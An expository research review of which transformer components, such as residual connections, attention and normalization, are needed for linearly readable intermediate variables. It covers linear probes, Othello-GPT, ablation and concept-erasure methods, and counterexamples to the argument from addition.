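# Which parts of a neural network's architecture are needed for linearly represented intermediate variables?

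## What is a linearly represented intermediate variable, and which parts of a transformer could it depend on?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers, called activations, from the list before it. A list of *d* activations is also a point in *d*-dimensional space, and much research on how neural networks work internally looks for directions in that space that correspond to something meaningful.

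An intermediate variable is a quantity that the solution of a task computes on the way from input to output. For example, a program that adds up a column of figures keeps a running total. A network that predicts legal moves in a board game from the moves so far can use the current position, even if its input never includes the board. Lewis Smith's *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) gives the example of a loop counter, which has a definite role in a procedure but corresponds to nothing in the input or the output.

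Researchers can often recover such variables by taking just a weighted sum of a network's activations. Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models. Transformers are unusual in that every layer adds its output to one running total. The weighted sums may work because of that design or some other component, or they may work in almost any trained network.

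### Directions and linear probes

Suppose a toy network has just two activations, $h = (h_1, h_2)$, and stores two things in them: a count $k$ of events so far, and a flag $s$ that is 1 if an alarm has gone off and 0 otherwise. Each event adds the vector (2, 1) and the alarm adds (−1, 2), so that

$$h = k\,(2, 1) + s\,(-1, 2).$$

After three events, the activations are (6, 3) without an alarm and (5, 5) with one. The weighted sum $0.4h_1 + 0.2h_2$ is 3 in both cases. The count has a linear representation because an affine function of the activations (a weighted sum plus a constant, here zero) recovers it whether or not there was an alarm.

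The direction in which a variable moves the activations can differ from the direction of the weights that read it back. If the alarm added (1, 1) instead, each event would still move the activations along (2, 1), but the weights that isolate the count would be (1, −1).

A network can represent a variable without representing it linearly. For example, the two activations determine whether the count is odd, but no affine function of $h$ computes this. As $k$ goes from 0 to 1 to 2 with the flag fixed, an affine function of $h$ steadily increases, steadily decreases or stays constant, while the correct answer goes from no to yes to no. A small nonlinear function could compute it.

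The standard test for whether a variable is linearly represented is a linear probe. Researchers freeze a trained network and record its activations on many inputs for which they know the variable's true value. They then fit a linear classifier or regression to predict that value from the activations, and score it on held-out inputs. Often they also fit a small nonlinear network to the same activations. If it does much better, the variable is present in some other form. A high score proves little without controls, because some variables are easy to guess from the input alone.

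### The transformer block

A transformer cuts its input into tokens (pieces of words, or single moves in the case of a game) and keeps one activation vector $x_t$ for each token position $t$. A stack of blocks then updates these vectors. In a common arrangement each block does so in two steps:

$$m_t = x_t + \sum_{i} \mathrm{Attn}_i\big(N(x)\big)_t$$

$$x_t^{\mathrm{next}} = m_t + \mathrm{MLP}\big(N(m_t)\big)$$

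Attention (the Attn terms) is the only part of the block that moves information between positions. At position $t$, each attention head averages the vectors at positions up to and including $t$, using weights $A_{tj}$ that sum to one, and multiplies the result by two matrices, giving $W_O \sum_j A_{tj} W_V x_j$. The weights depend on the vectors, but once the weights are fixed, the output is a linear function of the vectors.

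The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer applies the same nonlinear function to each position separately. It typically has the form $W_2\,\phi(W_1 x)$, where $\phi$ is a simple function such as one that sets negative numbers to zero.

Normalization, written $N$, rescales a vector to a standard size. RMSNorm divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries; LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the entries, then divides by their standard deviation. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) leave normalization out of their equations, reasoning that, up to a scaling factor, it is an affine map that can be merged into the neighbouring weights. But the scaling factor changes from one vector to the next, which can matter. For example, RMSNorm would turn the toy network's (2, 1) and (6, 3) into the same vector, losing the difference between one event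 and three.

The residual connection is the plain $x_t$ in the first equation and the plain $m_t$ in the second: each layer's input, carried past the layer and added to its output. Because every block does this, the vector at any depth is the sum of the original token embedding and everything that the layers so far have added. That running sum is the residual stream. A weighted sum of a sum splits into parts, so for any probe weights $w$,

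$$w \cdot x_t^{\mathrm{final}} = w \cdot x_t^{\mathrm{embedding}} + \sum_{\mathrm{layers}} w \cdot (\text{output of that layer at } t),$$

and a researcher can trace a probe's reading back to the layers that produced it. Elhage and colleagues stress how rare such a purely additive channel is. Even ResNets, the image networks that made residual connections popular, apply nonlinear functions to theirs.

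This makes the residual stream the obvious candidate explanation for linear codes, although the addition doesn't determine the form in which a layer writes a variable. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) suggest that linear codes may instead arise simply because a matrix multiplication can easily pick out a different subset of linear features for each neuron. They leave a full explanation to later work. If they are right, linear codes don't depend on the residual stream, because nearly every neural network multiplies its activations by matrices, including those without attention or residual connections.

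### The linear representation hypothesis and its versions

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that neural networks represent features as directions in activation space. "Feature" here loosely means any property of the input or step of the computation that a researcher might look for. One source of the idea is work on recurrent networks, which, unlike transformers, read a sequence one step at a time. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that arithmetic roughly works on the word vectors of such a network, so that king minus man plus woman gives a vector near queen. But those vectors are learned inputs, so they provide little evidence about variables that a network computes along the way. The hypothesis's name became common much later. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) count two new papers that used the term in 2022 and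 447 in 2025.

Smith's essay distinguishes a strong form of the hypothesis, that all the features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak form, that some are. Smith considered the weak form well supported and the strong form "much more speculative". In a later review of the essay, Smith wished the title had said "is wrong".

The strong form has counterexamples. Lee and colleagues list transformers that place the days of the week on a circle, and a recurrent network that stores token positions in nested shells. Whether the circle counts as nonlinear depends on the definition. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) separates the claim that features are one-dimensional from the claim that they behave linearly, meaning that they combine by addition and grow in intensity by scaling. A circle needs two dimensions, so it contradicts the first claim, but it can still be linear in the second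 sense, with an affine map recovering both of its coordinates.

The weak form has the opposite trouble. A single good example makes it true, and no failure can refute it, since a defender can always reply that the feature in question was not among the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore propose to drop the general claim and state a specific one each time. Fix a model $M$, a location $l$ inside it, a feature $f$ and a distribution $D$ of inputs. The feature is linearly represented there if some matrix $W$ and constant vector $b$ satisfy

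$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\,\ell\big(W h_l(x) + b,\ f(x)\big)\big] \le \varepsilon,$$

where $h_l(x)$ is the activation vector at $l$, $\ell$ is a measure of error and $\varepsilon$ is the error that the researcher will tolerate. For a classifier this just says that a linear probe must be wrong no more often than a stated rate.

The inequality shows whether a variable can be read from the activations, but not whether the network uses it, because activations can encode information as a by-product that has no effect on anything downstream. Testing whether the network uses the variable requires changing the activations so that they encode a different value, then checking that the output changes to match.

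We can then test whether a component is needed by training a version of $M$ without it, keeping $f$ and $D$ the same, and checking whether the inequality still holds. Choosing $l$ is awkward if the removed component is the residual connections, because the network then has no residual stream to probe. The experimenter has to choose another place to probe, and that choice may affect the result. Lee and colleagues also warn that evidence for one model does not guarantee anything about a model with a different architecture.

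### Othello-GPT

The best-studied example of a linear intermediate variable comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so the current position has to be worked out from the list of moves.

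Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an 8-layer transformer with 512-dimensional vectors on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its only input was the sequence of squares played, and its only task was to predict the next move. After training, its top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20%, not much better than the 27–29% on an untrained network, while nonlinear probes got down to 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly.

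A year later Nanda and colleagues overturned that reading by changing the labels. Instead of black and white they asked the probe for "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. A black disc counts as "mine" when it is black's turn and "yours" when it is white's. Their accuracies, in percent, at eight successive places in the residual stream of the same network were:

| Place | Black or white, linear probe | Black or white, nonlinear probe | Mine or yours, linear probe |
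|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 |
| 2 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| 3 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| 4 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| 5 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| 6 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| 7 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| 8 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

Algebra shows why the labels matter. Write $c = +1$ for a black disc and −1 for a white one, $p = +1$ when black is to move and −1 when white is, and $u = +1$ for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Then $u = c\,p$, and so $c = u\,p$. If the network stores $u$ and $p$ along separate directions, a linear probe can't recover colour from them. Black corresponds to the $(u, p)$ pairs (1, 1) and (−1, −1), white to (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners of a square from the other. A nonlinear probe can multiply $u$ and $p$, which explains why it succeeds.

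Even the 75% score overstates how much the black-and-white probe found in the network. Nanda and colleagues scored 61.8% without using the network, by guessing the most likely state of each square at each point in the game. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that every probe score should be compared with a floor like this one, which is what simple inputs already predict, and a ceiling, which is the most that the full input could predict.

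The same pattern has since been found in Sudoku. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an 8-layer transformer on solving traces. Linear probes for the digit in each cell reached only about 80% accuracy, but probes for whether a digit was already present in a given row, column or box were perfect in the middle layers. The rules of Sudoku refer to whether a digit is already present, just as the rules of Othello refer to a player's own discs and the opponent's rather than to black discs as such.

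This seriously complicates comparisons between architectures. Suppose someone trains a network without attention on Othello, probes it for "mine" and "yours", and gets 75% accuracy. The network may lack a linear code because it lacks attention. Or it may represent black and white linearly instead, in which case the probe tested the wrong variable. A fair test requires probing for several plausible variables before concluding that a network has no linear code. It also requires matching the training data, because the data affects probe accuracy too. When Li and colleagues trained the same architecture on about 140,000 championship games instead of the random ones, even the nonlinear probes had error rates of at least 9.4%.

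Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network uses these directions by editing its activations. To turn a disc from "yours" into "mine", they added the probe's "mine" direction to the residual stream at every layer, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 test positions, the average number of errors was 0.10, against 2.72 with no edit. They also found a linear representation of which discs the latest move had flipped, which is not given in the move list and is a step towards computing the board position. Subtracting that direction also changed the predictions, but left more errors (0.49, against 1.69 with no edit).

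A linear probe can sometimes read a variable from a network whose predictions don't respond to edits of that variable. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) trained versions of the network with as little as one layer and one attention head. The smallest still predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe read "mine" and "yours" from it about as well as from the first layer of the full model, where accuracy was 90.8%. But editing the board represented in the one-layer model did not change its predictions to match. A four-layer model with one head per layer did respond to such edits. In the full model, edits at the last two layers had no effect, even though probe accuracy there was near its peak.

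The one-layer result shows that a readable code does not require depth. It does not test which components are needed, because a one-layer transformer still has attention, an MLP layer and residual connections. Later extensions do not test this either. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) trained seven language models on Othello, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and found that their internal representations line up closely after a linear mapping from one model to another. All seven are transformers, and the comparison did not use linear probes for discs. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) includes recurrent networks and the state-space model Mamba, which replaces attention with a recurrent state, but it measures how far a model's predictions on new tasks respect the board position, not whether the position is linearly readable. In November 2026, *From States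 to Dynamics* still used the original 8-layer design, to examine how it handles rule violations.

### Three meanings of "necessary"

The claim that linearly represented variables need residual connections, or attention, can mean any of three things, and evidence for one may be no evidence for another.

The claim that a component is needed can mean that no network without it can represent the variable linearly, whatever its weights. One counterexample refutes this, whether its weights were trained or set by hand. For residual connections around MLP layers, a counterexample is easy to build. If $\phi$ sets negative numbers to zero, then $x = \phi(x) - \phi(-x)$, so an MLP layer with enough neurons can copy its input to its output while also computing something else. A linear representation can therefore pass through the layer intact without a residual connection. Some way of moving information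 between tokens is necessary, though it need not be attention. Without it, the vector at each position depends only on the token at that position, so no probe of any kind could find an Othello board in it.

More often the claim is about training, meaning that suitable weights exist but gradient descent does not find them. A hand-built counterexample would not refute this claim, so the evidence has to come from trained networks. Preferably, each design is trained many times with settings tuned for it, since a poor learning rate can look like a missing capacity. The informative failure would be a network that plays well but represents the board in a form that only a nonlinear probe can read. A network that never learns to play legal moves gives no information about linear codes.

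The mildest claim is that a component affects only the geometry of the linear code. Training without it still produces a linear code, but one that, say, spreads over more dimensions or points in a different direction at each layer. In the Sudoku transformer, Kniazev and Fijalkow tested probes fitted at one layer on other layers, without refitting them. Probes from layers 4 to 7 worked almost perfectly on all four of those layers, while probes from layers 1 to 3 didn't transfer to any later layer. So a direction means the same thing throughout layers 4 to 7. Residual connections are a natural explanation, because what a layer adds to the residual stream stays there until another layer removes it. A network without them might rotate the code at every layer. Probes fitted separately at each layer would then score just as well, and the survey's inequality would still hold throughout, but a probe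 or an edit carried over from one layer to the next would fail.

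## How can an experiment show that a component is necessary?

Researchers can delete a component from a trained network, for example by setting its output to zero, or they can train a new network without it, which is called an architectural ablation. Deletion shows whether that particular network relies on the component, but only an architectural ablation shows whether training produces a linear code without it.

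### Deleting a component and training without it

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers*, used both methods on PatchTST, a transformer that forecasts series such as electricity use or weather readings and treats each patch of 16 points as a token. They used linear probes to read properties that are not linear in those points, such as which quartile a patch's variance falls in. Probe accuracy on the token embeddings was between 28% and 55%, compared with 25% for guessing, and it rose by an average of 26.7 percentage points after the first block. Kim and Kim then set attention's output to zero in trained models, and also trained new models without attention. In both cases, the MLP layers alone produced nearly the same gain, and the new models forecast within a few percent of the full ones.

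With attention's output deleted, PatchTST's trained MLP layers could still make these properties linear. Models retrained without attention also learned to represent them linearly. But a patch's variance depends only on numbers inside one token, so the model doesn't need to move information between tokens to compute it. The result therefore doesn't extend to a variable like the state of an Othello board, which depends on many tokens.

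The two methods agree here, but deletion can exaggerate a component's importance because the later layers receive inputs unlike any in training. This makes it nearly useless for testing residual connections, which carry each layer's input forward even when attention is deleted. Without them, a layer that learned to add a small correction to its input passes on only the correction. The network would almost certainly fail, whether or not linear codes depend on the residual stream.

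Deletion can also understate a component's importance, because other components seem to compensate. Researchers call this self-repair. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer an explanation based on four language models that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues weakened that signal by degrees, with $\lambda$ running from 1 (normal) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (the signal for the opposite verdict). The contribution of a later component $r$ roughly followed a straight line:

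$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A component with a negative slope always counteracts the signal, and its effect shrinks as the signal shrinks. Suppose a neuron adds 5 to the score for "true" and one of these components subtracts 2 in response. Deleting the neuron removes both effects, so the score falls by only 3 even though the network has not repaired itself.

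Backup components cause a similar problem. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows that measurements on the intact network can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from a component that does nothing. The paper proposes deleting the main components first, then measuring how much this increases the effect of deleting each remaining component.

### Networks that fail to learn the task

Training without the component avoids these problems, since the remaining parts can adapt from the start. But the new network may not learn the task, and then we can't tell how it would have represented the variable. This is a serious risk for residual connections and normalization, because deep networks that lack either one are often hard to train.

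The simplest safeguard is to exclude models that fail to learn the quantities being probed. Garg trained transformers of five sizes to pool the results of simulated studies, and left the smallest out of the comparisons because it didn't reliably learn these quantities.

Partial failure to learn the task is harder to notice. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) compared Mamba with Pythia, a transformer language model, at 1.4 billion parameters each, using probes for the type of the innermost open bracket in a sequence. In a first pass, the probe scored near chance on one Pythia run and 81% on one Mamba run. The two runs also differed in how well they did their task, so the gap was not clear evidence of an effect of architecture. When Jiang probed each model at the first point in training where it reached a fixed task accuracy, and again at the end of training, all four probe scores were between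 84% and 87%.

Even networks with matched accuracy on the training distribution may rely on different solutions, and testing them on harder inputs can reveal this. Jiang also trained small networks to track the parity of 40-bit strings, and at that length probes read parity almost perfectly from the last layer of every architecture. On 120-bit strings, the LSTM was still always right, while Mamba was right 77% of the time and the transformer 67%.

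The networks being compared must also have the same training target, because the effect of a different target could easily be mistaken for the effect of a missing component. Jiang trained some transformers to predict the type of the innermost open bracket and others, on the same bracket sequences, to predict only the nesting depth. In the third of four layers, a linear probe for bracket type was 96% accurate on the networks trained to predict type and 54% accurate on those trained to predict depth, where guessing gives 50%.

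Controlling for one difference between networks can also introduce another. Jiang added a gate to the transformer's attention layers and narrowed the MLP layers to keep the number of parameters roughly constant. Because both the attention and MLP layers had changed, Jiang declined to attribute the new network's behaviour to the gate.

### Deleting a direction does not delete the variable

Even if a variant learns the task and a linear probe can read the variable from its activations, the linear representation could be a by-product that the network doesn't use. Researchers can check by editing the variable in the activations, as Nanda and colleagues did with Othello discs, or by removing it and measuring whether the network gets worse at its task.

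A common version of this test deletes the one direction that the probe found. If $\hat w$ is that direction, scaled to length one, the experimenter replaces each activation vector $h$ with

$$h' = h - (\hat w \cdot h)\,\hat w$$

while the network runs. Researchers often take a large fall in accuracy as evidence that the network needs the variable, and no fall as evidence that it doesn't. Jiang shows that neither conclusion follows.

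The study used three main tasks. In the parity task, the network reads bits and must output at each step whether the number of ones so far is odd. In a permutation task, each token shuffles three objects in one of two ways, and the network must track which of the six possible orders they are in. In the bracket task, called Dyck-2 after the formal language of balanced brackets, it must give the current nesting depth, up to 10. Jiang trained four-layer transformers, LSTMs, GRUs and two versions of Mamba, all with 128-dimensional activations, and repeated each run with four random seeds. Jiang also fine-tuned pretrained models, including Pythia with 160 million parameters and Mamba with 130 million. The LSTMs and GRUs had residual connections between their layers, so the study can't show whether linear codes need those connections, but its method is useful here.

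Deleting the probe's direction reduced the networks' accuracy by close to a third on bracket depth, but by at most 4.9% on parity and permutations. Jiang then fitted a new probe to the altered activations, and in 58 of 60 runs it scored within 0.02 of the old one. On bracket depth, probe accuracy in the transformer's first layer was 1.000 both before and after the deletion. On parity, in Mamba's last layer, it went from 0.987 to 0.988. The variable was still there in both cases, even though task accuracy fell on bracket depth. This undermines the usual interpretation of the accuracy losses, which is that the networks use depth and make little use of parity.

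Suppose a network stores a binary variable $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and a probe reads the first coordinate. Deleting that direction leaves $h' = (0, y)$. The old probe now fails, but a new one can read $y$ from the second coordinate without loss. If the rest of the network reads the first coordinate, the network fails at the task even though $y is still available. If it reads the second, its output doesn't change, even though it depends on $y$ completely. Deleting one direction therefore tests whether the network depends on that direction, not whether it needs the variable. Checking whether $y$ is still available requires fitting only one more probe.

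Deleting the probe's direction sometimes barely changes the activations. Probes are usually easier to fit after rescaling every coordinate to the same variance, but converting their weights back to the original scale can produce a direction along which the activations hardly vary. In the pretrained Mamba on parity, the activations varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one, so deleting the probe's direction could not show what the network uses.

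### Erasing everything that a linear probe can read

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, had already observed that removing a single direction is not enough, and proposed iterative nullspace projection. It fits a linear classifier for the variable, then projects the activations onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors that its weights map to zero. It fits a new classifier to what remains and repeats the process until no classifier does better than always guessing the most common label. For a binary variable, each round removes one direction. These directions are orthogonal, so if $w_1, \dots, w_k$ have length one, the result is

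$$h' = h - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (w_i \cdot h)\, w_i.$$

In the two-coordinate example, the first round removes the first coordinate, the next removes the second, and no probe can then recover $y$.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether a language model uses a property by erasing that property from the model and measuring how much worse it predicted words. Deleting many directions harms predictions regardless of what the directions encode, so they compared the result with deleting the same number of random directions. They also gave the model the correct labels for the erased property and retrained its later layers, to check that the worse predictions came from losing that property and not from other information erased with it.

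The random control can overturn a conclusion. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer repeated the experiment on BERT, an early language model, removing information about each word's grammatical role. Nullspace projection needed 779 projections and cut word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 9%. The same number of random projections cut it to 5%, so the drop was not evidence that BERT uses grammatical roles. The method from *LEACE* (2023), which computes a linear erasure directly from a formula, gave a clearer answer. It needed to remove only 41 directions and lowered accuracy to 87%, whereas removing 41 random directions left it at 94%.

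Jiang applied nullspace projection with random controls to every network. The table gives the average results for parity. "Loss" is the share of the network's above-chance accuracy that the deletion removed. Chance accuracy for a refitted probe is 0.5.

| Network | Directions removed | Refitted probe's accuracy | Loss, probe directions | Loss, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 96 | 0.656 | 0.945 | 0.001 |
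| Mamba, 4 layers | 72 | 0.512 | 0.464 | 0.000 |
| Mamba-2, 4 layers | 66 | 0.517 | 0.972 | 0.000 |
| LSTM, 4 layers | 100 | 0.859 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| GRU, 4 layers | 100 | 0.646 | 0.779 | 0.024 |
| Pythia, pretrained | 140 | 0.538 | 0.713 | 0.024 |
| Mamba, pretrained | 255 | 0.635 | 0.886 | 0.013 |

In the earlier test, deleting a single direction reduced performance by 3.6% in the pretrained Pythia and 0.02% in the pretrained Mamba. Deleting the larger subspace reduced it by 71% and 89%, respectively, while deleting random subspaces of the same size reduced it by less than 3%.

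This is a convincing case against single-direction deletion, but weaker evidence about any one network. Erasure was often incomplete: after Jiang removed 100 directions from the LSTM, a new probe still recovered parity with 86% accuracy. By the paper's own argument, some of the LSTM's loss may therefore reflect fragility to removing those directions. Results also varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for the pretrained Pythia. Finally, parity was the answer the networks had learned to give, and most of the tested layers were at or near the end of the network, where that answer must be present for the output layer to use it.

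Nullspace projection also erases only what linear probes can detect. In one run of the small Mamba, it lowered the refitted probe's accuracy to 0.514 without hurting the network's performance. Since this was the last layer, parity presumably remained in a form that the linear probes missed. Ravfogel and colleagues found the same limit when they erased gender from word vectors. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%. So if a network performs just as well after the erasure, it may be using a nonlinear code for the same variable.

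In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) describe a method that avoids this limit. They train an encoder to remove an attribute from a representation, and a decoder to rebuild the original from the stripped version and the attribute's value. If the reconstruction is perfect and the stripped version is statistically independent of the attribute, no probe, linear or nonlinear, can recover the attribute from the stripped version, which keeps all the other information. Training only approximates these conditions. The decoder can also rebuild the representation with a different value of the attribute, which could be useful for experiments that edit variables without a linear code.

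### Probing and editing the same vector

When comparing architectures, an experimenter can accidentally fit the probe on one vector and edit another, because software libraries save the activations of different networks at different points. A Mamba block, for example, returns its output separately from the residual stream, which does not yet include that output. Saving only the stream therefore gives the vector from one block earlier. Jiang found that this vector differed from the correct one by 31% of its length in the middle of the network and by over 90% at either end.

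The library code for Pythia instead returns the residual stream before each block, plus a last entry taken after the final normalization. A probe fitted on that entry reads a normalized vector, while an edit to the last block's output changes an unnormalized one. The code raises no error in either case. To fix this, Jiang probed and edited the sum immediately after each block, before any final normalization, in every network. The pretrained Mamba had seemed to have no layer where deleting a single direction hurt its performance on bracket depth, but when the probe and the edit used the same vector, the loss reached 46% at one layer.

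In a network without residual connections, each layer receives only the previous layer's output. A fair experiment therefore compares that output with the transformer's whole residual stream, not with the output of a single transformer layer.

Comparing just one layer per network is also risky, because the layer where a variable is easiest to read may not be the layer where removing it has the largest effect. When *LEACE* erased parts of speech from BERT one layer at a time, the largest effect came at layer 11, although probes read them best in earlier layers. In Pythia, by contrast, bracket depth was most readable in the last of the twelve layers, but deleting the probe's direction had the largest effect four layers earlier.

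### Measuring how linear a code is

Removing a component might make the representation of a variable less linear without destroying it. Researchers often measure this by comparing the accuracy of a small nonlinear probe with that of a linear probe on the same activations. For black and white discs in the later layers of Othello-GPT, the gap was about 23 percentage points, although changing the labels closed it.

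One weakness of the measure is that a nonlinear probe can compute the variable even when the network hasn't. PatchTST's embedding retains all 16 points of a patch, and Kim and Kim found that an MLP probe performs as well there as at any later layer. The gap between linear and MLP probes at the embedding therefore shows only that the network hasn't yet done a calculation that the MLP probe can do. Probing an untrained network helps to detect this. Li and colleagues found that nonlinear probes on an untrained Othello network had error rates of about 26%, hardly better than linear ones, so the probes weren't computing the board state themselves.

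Nonlinear probes are also better at memorizing. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, corrected for this in a study of 25 language models. They gave each word form a random label, trained the same probes on those labels, and defined selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. Their corrected gap is

$$\mathrm{Gap} = \mathrm{Sel}_{\mathrm{nonlinear}} - \mathrm{Sel}_{\mathrm{linear}}.$$

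Nonlinear probes were slightly more accurate than linear ones at identifying a word's dictionary form, but after correction the linear probes consistently scored higher. A small advantage for a nonlinear probe is therefore weak evidence of a nonlinear code.

In Jiang's small networks, the uncorrected gap was at most 0.75 points at the layers where the variable was most clearly readable. The gap was 6 points for bracket depth in Mamba's first layer, which suggests that an encoding can start out partly nonlinear and become linear in later layers.

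### Variables that a probe can read but the network may not use

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers to predict the next symbol in sequences with at least 20 types of bracket. To close a bracket correctly, the network has to find the innermost bracket still open. Linear probes could read the nesting depth (with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true values) and, less well, the distance between brackets in the tree that the nesting forms (0.35).

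When Sharma and colleagues removed the depth directions from the residual stream, accuracy didn't change in the harder versions of the task. Removing eight directions that encoded distance lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, while removing eight random directions lowered it by 48.5. But when they stopped the second layer from attending to the innermost open bracket, accuracy fell by 96.7 points, compared with 1.4 for blocking a random connection. They concluded that depth and distance are readable but not necessary for the network's predictions.

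Their evidence for this is incomplete. They don't report refitting the probes, so both variables may still have been represented in other directions. They also fitted the probes after the last layer, when the network had already applied attention. When they removed the probe's directions from the queries and keys, the vectors used to compute attention weights, the weight on the correct bracket fell by between 0.78 and 0.89. The network therefore seems to use these directions to compute its attention weights.

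Elazar and colleagues provide a cleaner example. A linear probe detected the starts of phrases in BERT with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer. They erased this information until linear probes did no better than guessing, but BERT's word predictions stayed just as accurate. BERT may still have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

Whether a network uses a variable also depends on what it has to predict. Nesting depth is of little help in predicting which type of bracket should close next. In Jiang's experiment, the network had to predict depth itself, and removing 32 depth directions reduced the small transformer's accuracy above chance by 83%, compared with 4% for random directions. A test of whether linear codes need some component should therefore use a variable that every network must compute to do the task, such as the board in Othello.

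## Does adding layer outputs together guarantee linear representations?

A transformer's residual stream is a sum of layer outputs, but this does not guarantee that the transformer represents variables linearly. Addition does not determine how a layer encodes a variable or how later layers use it.

### The argument from addition

Elhage and colleagues write that the residual stream "has a deeply linear structure". Setting normalization aside, each layer starts by multiplying the stream by a matrix, and ends by multiplying its result by another matrix and adding it back. If one layer writes with the matrix $W_O^1$ and a later one reads with $W_I^2$, the product $W_I^2 W_O^1$, which they call virtual weights, describes how strongly the first layer's output feeds the later layer, however many layers lie between them. They also found signs that some neurons remove information from the stream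 by subtracting what they read, since the output weights of these neurons point almost opposite to their input weights.

On this view, using linear codes helps a network. Suppose layer 3 computes a running count that layers 10 and 20 both need. If layer 3 writes the count along one direction, any later neuron can read it with a suitable choice of input weights. With a nonlinear code, each later layer that needs the count must first use neurons to decode it.

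Ordinary networks also start each layer with a matrix multiplication. Residual connections increase the number of layers that receive each layer's output directly. In a network without them, only layer 4 receives layer 3's output directly, whereas in a transformer every later layer does. The argument also shows only that linear codes are convenient, which is a reason to expect them but doesn't rule out others. Elhage and colleagues worked mostly with transformers of at most two layers and no MLP layers, where everything except the attention weights is linear. They call the lack of progress on MLP layers a major weakness of their work.

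### Hewitt's reply

John Hewitt's *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, an undated note, objects to arguments that infer the validity of interpretability methods from the transformer's architecture. One such method is steering, in which a researcher adds a vector to the activations to change the model's behavior. The note sets aside the linear representation hypothesis, but its reasoning applies to any argument that adding layer outputs together guarantees linear representations.

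Suppose a researcher adds a vector $v$ to the stream after layer $q$. Write $f_j$ for the function that layer $j$ computes, $h_j$ for the original stream after that layer and $h'_j$ for the altered one. By layer $\ell$, the stream has changed by

$$h'_\ell - h_\ell = v + \sum_{j=q+1}^{\ell}\big[f_j(h'_{j-1}) - f_j(h_{j-1})\big].$$

Addition guarantees only the first term. The rest can be almost anything, because the edit changes the input to every later layer, and MLP layers and normalization are nonlinear. A later layer could even output $-v$ and cancel the edit. So adding layer outputs together doesn't guarantee how the stream as a whole will respond.

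Hewitt then points out that a network without residual connections is also a weighted sum of its layers' outputs, with weight 1 on the latest layer and 0 on all the earlier ones. If being a sum of layer outputs made a transformer linear in some useful sense, every neural network would be linear in that sense. Beginning each layer with a matrix multiplication doesn't make it linear either, since a nonlinear function that starts with a linear step is still nonlinear.

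The comparison is correct, but residual connections change what happens to the vector by default. Without them, adding $v$ to $h$ changes the layer's output by $f(h+v) - f(h)$, so the layer has to learn to carry the vector forward. With them, the change also includes a separate $v$ term, so the vector passes through unless a layer learns to remove it.

Hewitt concedes that residual connections very likely make it easier to learn functions that use the additive flow of information, and that this may be why additive edits often work. But that is a claim about what networks tend to learn in training, so it needs evidence from trained networks.

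### Two counterexamples

A simple block shows that addition is not enough to make a variable linearly readable. Suppose a coordinate of the residual stream starts at 0, and a variable $y$ is either 1 or 2. When $y = 1$, the block adds +1 or −1 to the coordinate, and when $y = 2$, it adds +2 or −2. Some other property of the input, $s$, determines the sign. The coordinate then takes four values:

| Value after the block | −2 | −1 | +1 | +2 |
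|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y$ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The block adds its output to the stream exactly as a transformer block does, and the coordinate determines $y$. But no threshold on the coordinate separates the two values of $y$, because $y = 2$ at both its lowest and highest values. If the four values of the coordinate are equally common, the best threshold is right 75% of the time. A linear regression does no better than a constant guess, because the coordinate averages 0 for both values of $y$.

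Storing the sign in a second coordinate would not help. The points for $y = 1$ would be (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and those for $y = 2$ would be (2, 1) and (−2, −1). Both pairs have their midpoint at the origin, so no straight line can separate the two pairs.

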